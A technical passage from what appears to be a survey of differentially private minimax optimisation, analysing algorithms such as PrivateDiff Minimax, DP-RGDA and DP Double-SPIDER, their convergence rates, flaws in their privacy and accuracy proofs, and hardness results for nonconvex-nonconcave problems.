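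The general lower bound is about 14 times smaller than the upper bound for DP-SGDA. Part of that gap arises because DP-SGDA adds noise scaled to a whole gradient at every step, even when the gradient has barely changed since the previous step. PrivateDiff Minimax, the other algorithm in the same paper, adds noise to the changes in the gradient instead.

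## Reducing the noise by privatising gradient differences

Privatising changes in the gradient takes less noise than privatising the gradient itself, because a short step in x changes the gradient very little. Suppose G and L are both 1 and x moves by 0.03. Each record's gradient then changes by at most 0.03, so replacing one record moves the average change by at most 0.06/n, compared with 2/n for the average gradient. The change therefore needs 33 times less noise for the same privacy.

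However, an algorithm that keeps adding noisy changes to an old estimate also accumulates their noise, so it has to recompute the full gradient from time to time. PrivateDiff Minimax, the second algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, is designed around this trade-off.

In a minimax problem, the gradient in x also changes when y moves. PrivateDiff therefore keeps y close to the best response ŷ(x), where the gradient in x equals ∇Φ. Since Φ is L(1 + κ)-smooth, a step in x changes ∇Φ by at most L(1 + κ) times the length of the step.

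### One round of PrivateDiff

The algorithm maintains a noisy estimate v of ∇Φ. In each of R rounds it does the following:

1. With x fixed, take T₂ steps of stochastic gradient ascent in y, without noise. Step i has size 1/(μi).
2. In every T-th round, refresh v. This means discarding the old estimate, averaging the clipped gradients in x over a batch, and adding noise in proportion to the clipping limit G.
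3. In all other rounds, compute how the gradients in x have changed since the previous round. Clip each change to length L(1 + κ)‖xᵣ − xᵣ₋₁‖ + C₃, add the average change to v, and add noise in proportion to this smaller limit.
4. Move x by −ηv.
5. Add noise to a copy of y, so that the algorithm can release it.

At the end, the algorithm releases x and the noisy y from a random round.

The constant C₃ allows for the error in y, because y never reaches the best response exactly. Zhang and colleagues set it to at least 50κG/√T₂. Their accuracy theorem chooses T₂ of order (nε)^(4/3)/d^(2/3), or about 1,090 for 60,000 records, 100,000 dimensions and ε = 1. With these values C₃ is at least 1.5κG, so the limit on a change exceeds the limit on a whole gradient and the method does not reduce the noise. It reduces the noise only when T₂ exceeds 2,500κ², which is 250,000 ascent steps per round for κ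 = 10. More ascent steps take more computation but, according to the privacy theorem, require no extra noise.

### How often to refresh

The estimates below omit logarithms and constants, and s denotes √d/(nε), which is 0.0053 in the running example. In a run with R/T refreshes, each refresh needs noise of squared length s²R/T. Each gradient difference needs noise of squared length s²R‖xᵣ − xᵣ₋₁‖², and up to T of these noise terms accumulate before the next refresh.

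The smoothness of Φ limits the damage. If η is at most 1/(2L(1 + κ)), each round satisfies

Φ(xᵣ₊₁) ≤ Φ(xᵣ) − (η/2)‖∇Φ(xᵣ)‖² − (1/(4η))‖xᵣ₊₁ − xᵣ‖² + (η/2)‖v − ∇Φ(xᵣ)‖².

The last term contains the accumulated noise, which is proportional to the squared movement of x. The term before it is also proportional to the squared movement, but negative, and it outweighs the noise if η is at most about 1/(s√(TR)). Only the refresh noise then remains, and the average squared gradient norm is of order

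1/(ηR) + s²R/T.

Frequent refreshes increase the second term, while rare ones require a smaller step size, which increases the first term. The following table shows the trade-off for 1,090 rounds.

| Rounds between refreshes, T | Largest step size η | 1/(ηR) | Refresh noise, s²R/T | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0303 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0030 | 0.063 |
| 33 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.043 |
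| 100 | 0.57 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.044 |
| 1,090 (no further refresh) | 0.17 | 0.0053 | 0.00003 | 0.073 |

The two terms balance at T = s^(−2/3) and R = s^(−4/3), where both equal s^(4/3). The gradient norm of the empirical Φ is then of order

(√d/(nε))^(2/3).

In the running example this is 0.030, compared with 0.073 for DP-SGDA and 0.0053 for the general lower bound. Halving it takes 2.8 times as many records, rather than the four times that DP-SGDA needs.

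Zhang and colleagues note that this rate matches the best one they know of for private non-convex minimisation, but a better starting point can give a smaller bound in low dimensions. The full bound contains a factor Δ^(1/3), where Δ is the height of the starting point above the minimum of Φ. If x lies in a bounded set and every loss lies between 0 and M, replacing one record changes Φ(x) by at most M/n. The exponential mechanism draws a starting point with probability proportional to exp(−nεΦ(x)/(2M)), which makes Δ of order d/(nε). The gradient norm is then of order d^(2/3)/(nε), which is smaller than the previous rate whenever d is less than nε. With 1,000 dimensions and 60,000 records, it is 0.0017 instead of 0.0065. Drawing from this distribution can take time exponential in d, so the improvement is mostly of theoretical interest.

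### The missing noise in y

A more serious problem is that the privacy proof calculates the sensitivity of each update to v as if y were the same for both neighbouring datasets, so that replacing a record changes only one term of the average. But y is computed from the confidential data, and the gradient in x uses it before any noise is added. Replacing a record therefore also changes y, which changes the gradient of every other record.

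Even if replacing a record does not change the gradient in x while y is held fixed, that gradient can still depend on the data through y. For example, the loss xy + yz − y²/2 has gradient y in x for every record z. But the best response is y = x + z̄, where z̄ is the average record, so the gradient there is x + z̄.

Strong concavity limits the leak because the exact best response moves by at most 2G/(μn) when one record changes, which moves the average gradient in x by at most 2κG/n. The sensitivity of a full-batch refresh is therefore up to 2(1 + κ)G/n instead of 2G/n. Multiplying the noise by 1 + κ would account for this increase without changing how the rate depends on n and d.

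The noisy changes are harder to fix. Each one is the difference between a gradient at the current y and a gradient at the previous y, and both values of y depend on the data. The extra sensitivity can reach 4κG/n, however little x has moved. That is more than the sensitivity of a whole gradient at fixed y, so adding enough noise to cover it would cancel the advantage over DP-SGDA.

Kornowski (2024), in *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization*, identifies the same danger in a wider class of problems. In bilevel optimisation, y minimises an inner loss g(x, y) and x minimises an outer loss at that y. A minimax problem is the special case where g is −f. Kornowski shows that a single exact gradient of the outer problem can completely break privacy, even when the outer loss itself does not use the data. His own algorithm evaluates gradients only at a privately estimated y. It reaches a gradient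 norm of order

(√d_x/(nε))^(1/2) + (√d_y/(nε))^(1/3)

on the empirical loss, where d_x and d_y are the dimensions of x and y. With 100,000 dimensions in each, this is 0.25, which is worse than DP-SGDA but covers inner losses unrelated to the outer one.

The conference version of PrivateDiff does not close the gap. It prints the same two theorems without proofs, and its algorithm differs in one line, where Zhang and colleagues start each round's ascent from the noisy y instead of the noiseless one. They still use the result of the new ascent to compute the gradient in x before they add noise to that result. With the altered line, each round also subtracts a gradient at the noisy y, although the previous round added one at the noiseless y, so the gradient differences no longer add up to the current gradient.

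### How far the inner ascent can move

The proof bounds the sensitivity of the released y, to which step 5 adds noise, using a theorem from *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), which analyses the algorithmic stability of stochastic gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues quote the theorem as bounding the distance between the two outputs by (2G² + LM)/(μn), where M bounds the loss. But this expression has the units of a loss, not a distance. It fits the usual definition of algorithmic stability, which concerns changes in loss.

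A distance bound of order 1/n also cannot hold in every run when the ascent uses small batches. On the loss xy + yz − y²/2, with records between −1 and 1 and no projection or clipping, the ascent returns x plus the average of all the records it has drawn. Changing one record from −1 to 1 moves the output by about 2/n on average, but by 2/m in the unlikely case that every batch of m records contains it. The proof therefore requires a bound that holds with high probability, as it does when noise is added to a solver's output.

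Full-batch ascent removes this difficulty. It involves no random draws and converges geometrically, so the algorithm can bring y as close as necessary to the exact best response, which moves a distance of at most 2G/(μn). The theorem's noise formula also omits a factor of 1/μ that the explicit version below it includes. For AUC maximisation with one positive record in a hundred, μ is about 0.02, so the theorem's formula gives 50 times too little noise.

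### Comparing gradients from different records

Another problem affects accuracy. As printed, step 3 compares gradients from the current batch at the new pair (x, y) with gradients from the previous batch at the old pair. The two batches contain different records, whose gradients can differ by up to 2G even if x and y have not moved. Clipping these differences to a small limit would distort them badly. The accuracy proof's conclusion that clipping has no effect depends on applying the smoothness bound as if both gradients came from the same record.

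Computing both gradients on the same batch, or on the whole dataset, fixes this. For clipping to still have no effect, every record's loss must be smooth, which is a stronger assumption than Zhang and colleagues make.

Full batches also avoid a conflict between the accuracy and privacy theorems. The accuracy theorem uses batches of order (nε)^(4/3)/d^(2/3), or about 1,090 records here, while the explicit privacy formula requires about 3,700. The explicit noise levels for x are half of what the proof's inequalities require, but doubling them does not change the rate.

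### Repairing the privacy guarantee

The simplest repair is to add noise to y before using it in the gradient for x. The original sensitivity calculation is then correct conditional on the noisy y. Ignoring κ, the noise in y has length of order √(R d_y)/(nε), and it adds an error of the same order to the gradient in x. With 100,000 coordinates in y and 1,090 rounds, this error is 0.17, far above the target of 0.030. Using fewer rounds reduces the error, but the best achievable rate is then only that of DP-SGDA.

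If y has few coordinates, the same repair adds almost no error. In the running example, the extra error stays below 0.030 as long as y has fewer than about 3,000 coordinates. In AUC maximisation, y is a single number, so a corrected PrivateDiff could keep the improved rate.

When y is high-dimensional, a possible repair is to compute the best response ŷ(x) very accurately and rely on cancellation. Replacing a record moves ŷ(x) at both the current and the previous x. If these two values of x are close, the movements are nearly equal, so most of their effect on the change in gradient cancels. The remaining sensitivity is at most ‖xᵣ − xᵣ₋₁‖ times the largest difference between the second derivatives of Φ on the two datasets.

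Away from the boundary of the domain of y, the matrix of second derivatives of Φ is

∇²Φ = F_xx − F_xy F_yy⁻¹ F_yx, taken at y = ŷ(x),

where the subscripts denote second derivatives of the empirical loss. Replacing a record changes each block in two ways. It replaces one term in an average, and it moves the best response. If the second derivatives themselves change at most ρ times as fast as (x, y), each block changes by at most 2(L + ρG/μ)/n. Combining the blocks gives a sensitivity of at most

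2(1 + κ)²(L + ρG/μ)‖xᵣ − xᵣ₋₁‖/n.

This again shrinks as x moves less, so the rate of (√d_x/(nε))^(2/3) would still hold, with a worse dependence on κ. The argument needs an extra smoothness assumption, best responses inside the domain, and negligible solver error. The rate would also not depend on d_y, since only the gradient in x needs noise during training. This is consistent with *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (Lowy and Liu, 2025), which obtains rates for non-convex bilevel problems that do not depend on the dimension of the inner problem.

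Another option is to add noise to the gradients that update y and use differences for them as well. A more recent algorithm, DP-RGDA, does this, although its main purpose is to find better stationary points.

### Second-order stationary points

A point with a small gradient can be a minimum of Φ, a maximum or a saddle, meaning here a point where Φ curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, aim to exclude maxima and clear saddles. They look for a point x with

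‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ α and λ_min(∇²Φ(x)) ≥ −√(ρ_Φ α),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest downward curvature, and ρ_Φ is the Lipschitz constant of the second derivatives of Φ. Such a point is an approximate second-order stationary point. The tolerance for downward curvature is looser than the one for the gradient. With ρ_Φ = 1, a gradient norm of 0.030 allows curvature down to −0.17.

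For the two-weight loss (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², the second-order condition excludes the point θ = (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1, because the curvature along the direction (1, 1) is −2. With a third weight, the loss (θ₁θ₂θ₃ − 1)² has no curvature at the origin, so the origin satisfies the condition even though the loss there is still 1. For some problems the second-order condition is enough, because every local minimum is also a global one. Xu and colleagues give matrix sensing, the recovery of a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, as an example.

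### SPIDER and the DP-RGDA updates

DP-RGDA (differentially private recursive gradient descent-ascent) builds on SPIDER, a technique used in non-private optimisation to reduce the number of gradient evaluations. SPIDER computes an accurate gradient on a large batch, then updates it by adding changes measured on small batches. Each change is the difference between the same records' gradients at two nearby points, so it varies much less between records than the gradients do.

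Suppose the target error is 0.03, every step has length 0.03 and the other constants are 1. Estimating a gradient from scratch to this accuracy takes about 1,100 records. Estimating a change in the gradient from m records gives a squared error of at most 0.03²/m, and these errors add up over successive steps. With 33 records per step, the total after 33 steps is at most 0.03². Between refreshes, SPIDER therefore needs 33 records per step instead of about 1,100, although it evaluates each record's gradient twice.

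DP-RGDA keeps a running estimate of the gradient in x and another of the gradient in y:

1. Every q steps of x, it recomputes both gradients on a large batch and adds noise.
2. Between refreshes, it updates both estimates with noisy changes, measured on a small batch at two successive pairs (x, y).
3. It takes K ascent steps in y using the noisy estimate, updating both estimates each time, and selects the y with the smallest estimated gradient.
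4. It moves x using the noisy estimate of the gradient in x.

The algorithm avoids PrivateDiff's problem with y by updating y using only noisy gradients. This makes y a post-processing of private outputs, so it can appear in the next gradient for x without further noise being added to y. The movement of y can also stay small, because y follows a slowly changing estimate. Adding fresh noise to y in every round would instead make it jump by the length of that noise.

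However, the printed algorithm clips the average of the records' gradients instead of each record's gradient, so privacy depends on the assumption that no single record's gradient, or change in gradient, is too large. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues clip each record's contribution separately.

### Leaving points with downward curvature

When the estimated gradient is at least α long, DP-RGDA takes a step of fixed length downhill. Once the estimate is shorter than α, it tests the curvature:

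1. It stores the current x as an anchor and moves to a random point within distance r of it.
2. It takes ordinary gradient steps from there, adding up the squared lengths of the steps.
3. If the average squared length exceeds a threshold, it concludes that x has left the region, shortens the last step so that the average equals the threshold, and resumes normal descent.
4. If this does not happen within a set number of steps, it releases the anchor.

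The test works because downward curvature amplifies small displacements. Near the origin of (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², gradient descent with step size 0.05 multiplies a displacement along (1, 1) by about 1.1 per step, so a displacement of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 48 steps. Near a minimum, small enough steps shrink the displacement.

The test uses only noisy gradients that the algorithm has already computed, so it causes no further privacy loss. Measuring the curvature directly would require a d by d matrix of second derivatives, which needs far more noise than a gradient. Comparing values of Φ would also be difficult, because computing each value requires solving a maximisation problem.

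### The stated rates

Xu and colleagues state that, with high probability, DP-RGDA finds a second-order stationary point with

- α of order (√d/(nε))^(2/3) on the empirical loss
- α of order n^(−1/3) + (√d/(nε))^(1/2) on the population loss.

In the running example, these come to 0.030 and 0.026 + 0.073 = 0.098. The empirical rate and the schedule are the same as PrivateDiff's, with about 1,090 steps and a refresh every 33. DP-RGDA uses only gradients. Private algorithms for ordinary minimisation had already reached second-order stationary points at both rates, but Xu and colleagues note that those algorithms use second derivatives.

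The proofs do not establish these rates, for several reasons.

The proof's descent argument on the empirical loss wrongly treats the updates of x and y as a single gradient descent step on f, and concludes that f falls until its gradient is small. Because y takes gradient ascent steps, f need not fall. With equal step sizes, the iterates can spiral outwards, as they do on the loss xy − x²/2 − y²/4. The bound also contains the difference between the starting value of f and its minimum over both variables. If y is unconstrained, as the paper allows, this difference is infinite because f is strongly concave in y.

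The tracking argument for DP-SGDA bounds the distance from y to its best response and could replace this step. A rough calculation supports the rate for first-order stationary points. If y starts near its best response and x takes steps of order α, then y also moves by order α per step. The noise in both gradient estimates then stays of order α for α = (√d/(nε))^(2/3), up to powers of κ.

The proof compares two runs that start a distance r₀ apart along the direction of strongest downward curvature. The curvature drives them apart, but errors in the gradient estimates could push them back together. The proof bounds each run's errors separately by (√d/(nε))^(2/3). For the curvature to outweigh the errors, r₀ must then be at least four times this bound divided by √(ρ_Φ α), or about 0.70 in the running example with ρ_Φ = 1.

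But r₀ is only a small fraction of the perturbation radius r. It equals δ₂r/√d, where δ₂ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ₂ = 0.1, r would have to exceed 2,000, but the test has to stay close to the anchor. If the two runs shared the same privacy noise, as in the stability proof for DP-SGDA, most of the noise would cancel and a much smaller radius might be enough.

For the population loss, the privacy proof shows that one noisy estimate in x and one in y are each private, then composes only those two, although the algorithm releases many more over a run. The proof also limits the total number of records drawn to n, which would make composition unnecessary if each record appeared in only one batch. But it reduces the noise by assuming that every small batch is a random sample of the whole dataset. Without that reduction, the noise added to each gradient difference has to hide a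 record's 1/m share of a batch rather than its 1/n share of the dataset.

For the population loss, the proof sets the large batch to n records in one place and n^(2/3) in another, and gives two incompatible values for q. It also allows only (√d/(nε))^(−2/3) steps of x, or about 33. When the gradient norm is 0.073, a step of the length used in the proof lowers Φ by about 0.005, so if Φ starts 1 above its minimum, reaching a stationary point can take 190 steps.

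A corrected single-pass version has a slower rate. Reaching a gradient norm of α takes about 1/α² steps, and a refresh every 1/α steps keeps the sampling cost low. The noise from 1/α changes then accumulates between refreshes, so each small batch needs about √(d/α)/ε records to keep the total error at α. Fitting all the batches into n records gives

α of order n^(−1/3) + (√d/(nε))^(2/5).

The privacy term is 0.12 in the running example, instead of 0.073. Xu and colleagues attribute this slower rate to an earlier gradient-based method for private minimisation, and the faster rate to a method that uses the tree mechanism. This mechanism adds correlated noise so that the error in a running sum grows only logarithmically with the number of terms. DP-RGDA adds independent noise to each change, so it would probably need a similar mechanism to reach the faster rate in a single pass.

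## Losses that are not strongly concave on the maximising side

All the guarantees for stationary points so far assume that the loss is strongly concave in y. The AUC loss has this property, but the weighted-groups loss of distributionally robust optimisation is only linear in y. The losses of GANs and adversarial training are generally not even concave in y.

### What strong concavity was doing

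Let f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1. The best response is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the maximum over y is Φ(x) = |x|. At the minimum, x = 0, Φ has a kink and the best response jumps between −1 and 1. The proof for DP-SGDA requires the best response to move at most κ times as far as x, and no finite κ satisfies this at the jump. If x is 0.001 and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best response to the noisy x has the wrong sign 46% of the time.

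The jump also prevents the gradient's sensitivity from shrinking as the dataset grows. With the loss (x + z)y, the best response is the sign of x + z̄, where z̄ is the average record, and the gradient in x at that response is 1 or −1. When x is close to −z̄, replacing one record can flip the gradient from −1 to 1. Under strong concavity, replacing one record moves the exact best response by at most 2G/(μn). Xu, Tao and colleagues also rely on strong concavity to make second-order stationary points well defined, since a function has no second derivative at a kink.

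An obvious remedy is to subtract μy²/2 from the loss. The best response becomes x/μ, cut off at −1 and 1, and the value function becomes

Φ_μ(x) = x²/(2μ) if |x| ≤ μ, and |x| − μ/2 otherwise.

This function is smooth and lies below |x| by at most μ/2. With μ = 0.1, the bias is at most 0.05, but κ is about 10. Halving the bias doubles κ.

### Measuring stationarity at a kink

The gradient norm is a poor measure of progress on |x|. It equals 1 everywhere except at x = 0, so for any α below 1, finding an α-stationary point is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Lin and colleagues therefore use the gradient of a smoothed function, the Moreau envelope of Φ:

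Ψ(x) = min over w of Φ(w) + L‖w − x‖².

For |x| with L = 1, the envelope is x² when |x| ≤ 1/2 and |x| − 1/4 otherwise, which is the same function as Φ_μ with μ = 1/2. Its gradient near zero is 2x, so a point counts as α-stationary when it is within α/2 of the minimum. The envelope is used only to measure the result, and the algorithm never has to compute it.

If ‖∇Ψ(x)‖ ≤ α, then Φ has a subgradient of norm at most α at some point within α/(2L) of x. At a kink in one dimension, the subgradients are all the slopes between the left and right slopes, so zero is a subgradient of |x| at x = 0. The envelope is differentiable because Φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex whenever f is L-smooth. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) note in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that this convexity does not require f to be concave in y.

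The envelope also shows how small μ must be for the first remedy to work. If y lies in the unit ball, subtracting (μ/2)‖y‖² lowers Φ by at most μ/2. The minimising w then moves by at most √(μ/(2L)), which changes ∇Ψ by at most √(2Lμ). Keeping this error below α requires μ of order α²/L, so κ is of order L²/α².

### Slower rates without strong concavity

Lin and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent still converges on losses that are concave in y, provided that x moves much more slowly than y. They can no longer use the distance to the best response as the error, so they track the shortfall Φ(xₜ) − f(xₜ, yₜ). The argument below omits constants and writes G for the limit on the gradient in x and D for the diameter of the domain of y.

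1. Divide the run into blocks of B steps and compare y with the best response at the start of each block. Gradient ascent with step size 1/L gives an average shortfall of LD²/B.
2. Φ changes by at most η_xG² per step, because its slope is at most G. Over a block, this adds η_xG²B to the shortfall.
3. The sum is smallest when both terms are about GD√(Lη_x).
4. The descent argument for Ψ tolerates a shortfall of about α²/L, so η_x must be of order α⁴/(L³G²D²).
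5. If Ψ can fall by Δ in total, reaching a gradient norm of α takes about Δ/(η_xα²) steps, or L³G²D²Δ/α⁶.

For α = 0.1 with the other constants equal to 1, this is a million steps, compared with 100 when the loss is strongly concave and κ is constant. With stochastic gradients from single records, the count rises to order α⁻⁸, or 100 million steps.

Nested methods, which solve an auxiliary problem at every step, need only about α⁻³ exact gradients. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) addresses whether a method without inner loops, also using exact gradients, can match the best possible gradient count.

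### A heuristic for the cost of privacy

A rough estimate of what these slower rates cost under privacy needs only one assumption. Suppose that after T steps, the squared error without privacy is T⁻ᵃ, and that privacy noise simply adds its squared length, dT/(nε)². Balancing the two terms gives T = s^(−2/(1+a)), where s = √d/(nε), and a squared error of

s^(2a/(1+a)).

This is only a heuristic, but it reproduces the DP-SGDA rate for strongly concave losses when a = 1. The table uses 60,000 records, 100,000 dimensions and ε = 1, which gives s = 0.0053. The gradient is of Φ in the first row and of Ψ in the others.

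| Loss in y and method | Steps without privacy | a | Private gradient norm | Value | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave, descent-ascent | α⁻² | 1 | s^(1/2) | 0.073 | 190 |
| Concave, nested loops | α⁻³ | 2/3 | s^(2/5) | 0.12 | 540 |
| Concave, descent-ascent | α⁻⁶ | 1/3 | s^(1/4) | 0.27 | 2,600 |
| Concave, single-record SGDA | α⁻⁸ | 1/4 | s^(1/5) | 0.35 | 4,400 |

At a rate of s^(1/4), halving the gradient norm takes 16 times as many records, compared with four times for strongly concave losses.

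Proofs give the third row some support. The theorem of Lin and colleagues for noisy gradients still gives α⁻⁶ steps if the noise's total variance is at most α². With full batches, privacy noise is the only noise, and setting s²T equal to α² with T = α⁻⁶ gives α = s^(1/4). Smoothing gives the same exponent when y has few coordinates, because the DP-SGDA bound on the squared gradient norm is then of order κs and κ has to be about 1/α².

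The other rows for concave losses are less reliable. Nested methods need accurate inner solutions, and noise would make these less accurate. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the privacy theorem does not cover single-record batches in such a short run. Batches of about 590 records would meet the theorem's conditions and would also reduce the sampling noise enough for the third row to apply.

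### When the order of the players matters

Without concavity in y, what counts as a solution can depend on which variable is chosen first. Jin and colleagues give the example sin(x + y). If x is chosen first, some y makes the loss 1, so the min-max value is 1. If y is chosen first, some x makes the loss −1, so the max-min value is −1. The loss has no saddle point, not even a local one, because wherever both gradients are zero, the loss is at a maximum or a minimum in both variables at once, and one side can improve by changing its variable.

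For the loss sin(x + y), which x minimises and y maximises, the result of gradient descent-ascent depends on the relative step sizes. The loss converges to 1, the min-max value, if y takes larger steps, and to −1, the max-min value, if x does. With equal steps, x + y never changes, because both gradients equal cos(x + y) and x decreases by exactly as much as y increases. A run that starts with a loss of 0 therefore keeps that loss while x and y drift apart. Adding independent privacy noise to the equal-step version makes x + y wander at random.

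In machine learning x usually moves first, since an attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing the classifier. Jin and colleagues define a local solution for this order. A pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if

- y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y), and
- for every small enough radius r, x* is a local minimum of the largest loss that y can reach within distance r of y*.

For the loss −x² + 5xy − y², the origin is a local minimax point but not a local saddle point. With y fixed at 0, moving x away from 0 lowers the loss. Maximising over y gives y = 5x/2 and a loss of 21x²/4, which is smallest at x = 0. For the loss sin(x + y), every point where the loss is 1 is a local minimax point.

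Jin and colleagues prove that as the ratio of y's step size to x's grows, the stable limit points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. The theorem does not guarantee that the method converges. Local minimax points may not exist, and the global solution may not be stationary. For the loss 0.2xy − cos y with |y| ≤ 2π, the best x is 0 and the best responses are π and −π. The value function has a kink at x = 0, as |x| does. The gradient in x is ±0.63 at the two solutions, so no method that looks for zero gradients in both variables will find them.

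### Cycling without a stationary point

A small polynomial shows what can happen when there is nowhere to settle:

f(x, y) = xy − x²/4 + x⁴/8 + y²/4 − y⁴/8.

Under gradient descent-ascent with equal and very small steps, the squared distance r² from the origin changes at a rate proportional to r² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive when 0 < r < 1 and negative when r > √2, so every run that starts away from the origin ends up circling it at a distance between 1 and √2. The origin is the only point where both gradients are zero, and it repels the iterates.

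The solution of the minimax problem is x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1, where the gradient in x is not zero. Using a smaller step size for x does not stop the cycling. The same calculation with x² weighted by the ratio of the step sizes shows that the origin still repels the iterates and that they remain bounded. Extragradient and optimistic methods with very small steps also cycle, because they follow almost the same path as gradient descent-ascent. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021) study this kind of failure in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* and call such limits "spurious non-critical sets".

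### How hard stationary points are to find

Even when gradient descent-ascent cycles, a different algorithm might find a point where neither side can improve to first order. On a bounded domain, an approximate version of such a point always exists, but Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm for finding it is known. The standard example is to find another end of a path in an exponentially large graph, given one end. They also show that any algorithm that only evaluates f and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

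Their theorem requires joint constraints, meaning that the allowed values of y depend on x. The construction keeps x and y close together and uses a loss of the form F(x)·(x − y), which is linear in y. The hardness comes from the constraints, because polynomial-time algorithms can find stationary points of such a loss when x and y have separate domains, as they do in most machine-learning problems.

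Four papers from 2026 extend the result to separate domains:

- In February, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness when every variable lies between 0 and 1. Their loss encodes a circuit. Either all its gates work, or a failing gate forces x close to y and reveals the solution of another PPAD-hard problem.
- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that the number of evaluations must grow exponentially with the dimension, even when the accuracy α shrinks only polynomially. This bound does not depend on any unproven conjecture.
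- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic losses in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, treated the case where x and y are single numbers. Deterministic algorithms need at least order 1/√α evaluations. An algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy would solve every problem in CLS, a smaller class than PPAD that researchers also believe to be hard.

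The May and June results matter most for machine learning, where dimensions are high and the required accuracy is moderate. In ordinary non-convex minimisation, gradient descent finds an α-stationary point in O(1/α²) steps, whatever the dimension. No comparable guarantee is possible for general nonconvex-nonconcave losses, with or without privacy. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular GAN is hard to train.

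Privacy is a smaller obstacle. Replacing one record changes the stationarity error of any given pair (x, y) by order 1/n. With unlimited computing time, the exponential mechanism could therefore choose a pair with an error of order d/(nε), up to logarithms. For 60,000 records, 1,000 dimensions and ε = 1, d/(nε) is about 0.017.

### Structure that makes the problem easier

Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) show in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* that, for some nonconvex-nonconcave losses, an α-stationary pair can be reached in order α⁻² steps under two conditions. The first is a regularity condition near points where the gradient in y is close to zero. Without constraints, it holds if the matrix of second derivatives in y stays well away from singular there. The second is a compactness condition on the region the method explores.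 Neither condition requires y to be at a maximum, so the guarantee can be weak. For example, a pair where sin(x + y) = −1 is stationary, even though y is meant to maximise the loss and −1 is its minimum.

Adversarial training is easier to make private because each record has its own perturbation. The algorithm can search for a record's worst perturbation using only that record and the current model, then clip the resulting gradient in x. Replacing a record still changes only one term of the average, so the search adds no privacy loss and y needs no noise.

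If the search comes within ν of the true maximum, Jin and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent with a maximisation oracle applies. It bounds the average of ‖∇Ψ‖² by a term of order 1/√T plus 4Lν. Adding privacy noise to the gradient in their proof changes the first term to order √(1/T + s²), which levels off at s after about 1/s² steps, or 36,000 in the running example. The gradient norm is then of order √s = 0.073, the same as for strongly concave losses, although the loss need not be concave in y. The remaining difficulty is computational, because finding the worst perturbation for a neural network is itself a non-concave problem.

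### Private distributionally robust optimisation

In distributionally robust optimisation, duality can remove the maximisation altogether. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, study the problem of minimising

F(x) = max over p of Σᵢ pᵢ ℓ(x; zᵢ) − (λ/n) Σᵢ ψ(npᵢ).

Here p is a list of n non-negative weights that sum to one, and ℓ is a loss that need not be convex in x. The convex function ψ penalises weights that differ from 1/n. Earlier private work had covered worst-group risk with convex losses.

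DP-SGDA would be a poor choice for this problem. The maximising variable has one coordinate per record, and the gradient in pᵢ contains the unaveraged loss of record i. Hiding that loss would take noise at least comparable to it in each of the n coordinates. Xu, Ding and colleagues also point out the computation needed to project p at every step.

Their first reformulation is for the Kullback-Leibler penalty, ψ(t) = t log t − t + 1. The best weights are then proportional to exp(ℓ(x; zᵢ)/λ), and substituting them gives

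F(x) = λ log((1/n) Σᵢ exp(ℓ(x; zᵢ)/λ)).

The problem no longer contains a maximisation. For three records with losses of 0, 0 and 2 and λ = 1, the weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. F is 1.14, which is between the average loss of 0.67 and the largest loss of 2.

For other penalties, a scalar c takes the place of the constraint that the weights sum to one. Each weight then has its own separate maximisation, and the problem becomes

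F(x) = min over c of c + (λ/n) Σᵢ ψ*((ℓ(x; zᵢ) − c)/λ), where ψ*(s) = max over t of st − ψ(t).

A single minimising scalar, c, replaces the n maximising weights. The derivative in c is zero exactly when the implied weights sum to one. If c is not quite optimal, the resulting error in the gradient of F is at most G times the size of that derivative, where G bounds the norm of each record's gradient in x. A small joint gradient in (x, c) therefore guarantees a small gradient of F, and neither variable needs to move faster than the other.

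The algorithm for this second form, DP Double-SPIDER, estimates both gradients with noisy differences and periodic refreshes, as DP-RGDA does. At each step it moves c down its estimated gradient, then estimates the gradient in x at the new c and moves x down that gradient. Both algorithms use only noisy gradients in their updates, which avoids the flaw in PrivateDiff's privacy proof. The noise added to the gradient in c is small because c is a single number.

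With the same schedule as PrivateDiff, about s^(−4/3) steps and a refresh every s^(−2/3), the gradient norm of F on the empirical problem is of order

(√d/(nε))^(2/3),

up to logarithms, or 0.030 in the running example. This matches the best rate that the paper cites for private non-convex minimisation, and is far below the heuristic value of 0.27 for general concave losses. One sentence in the paper restricts the result to n of at most order d², but the theorem has no such condition.

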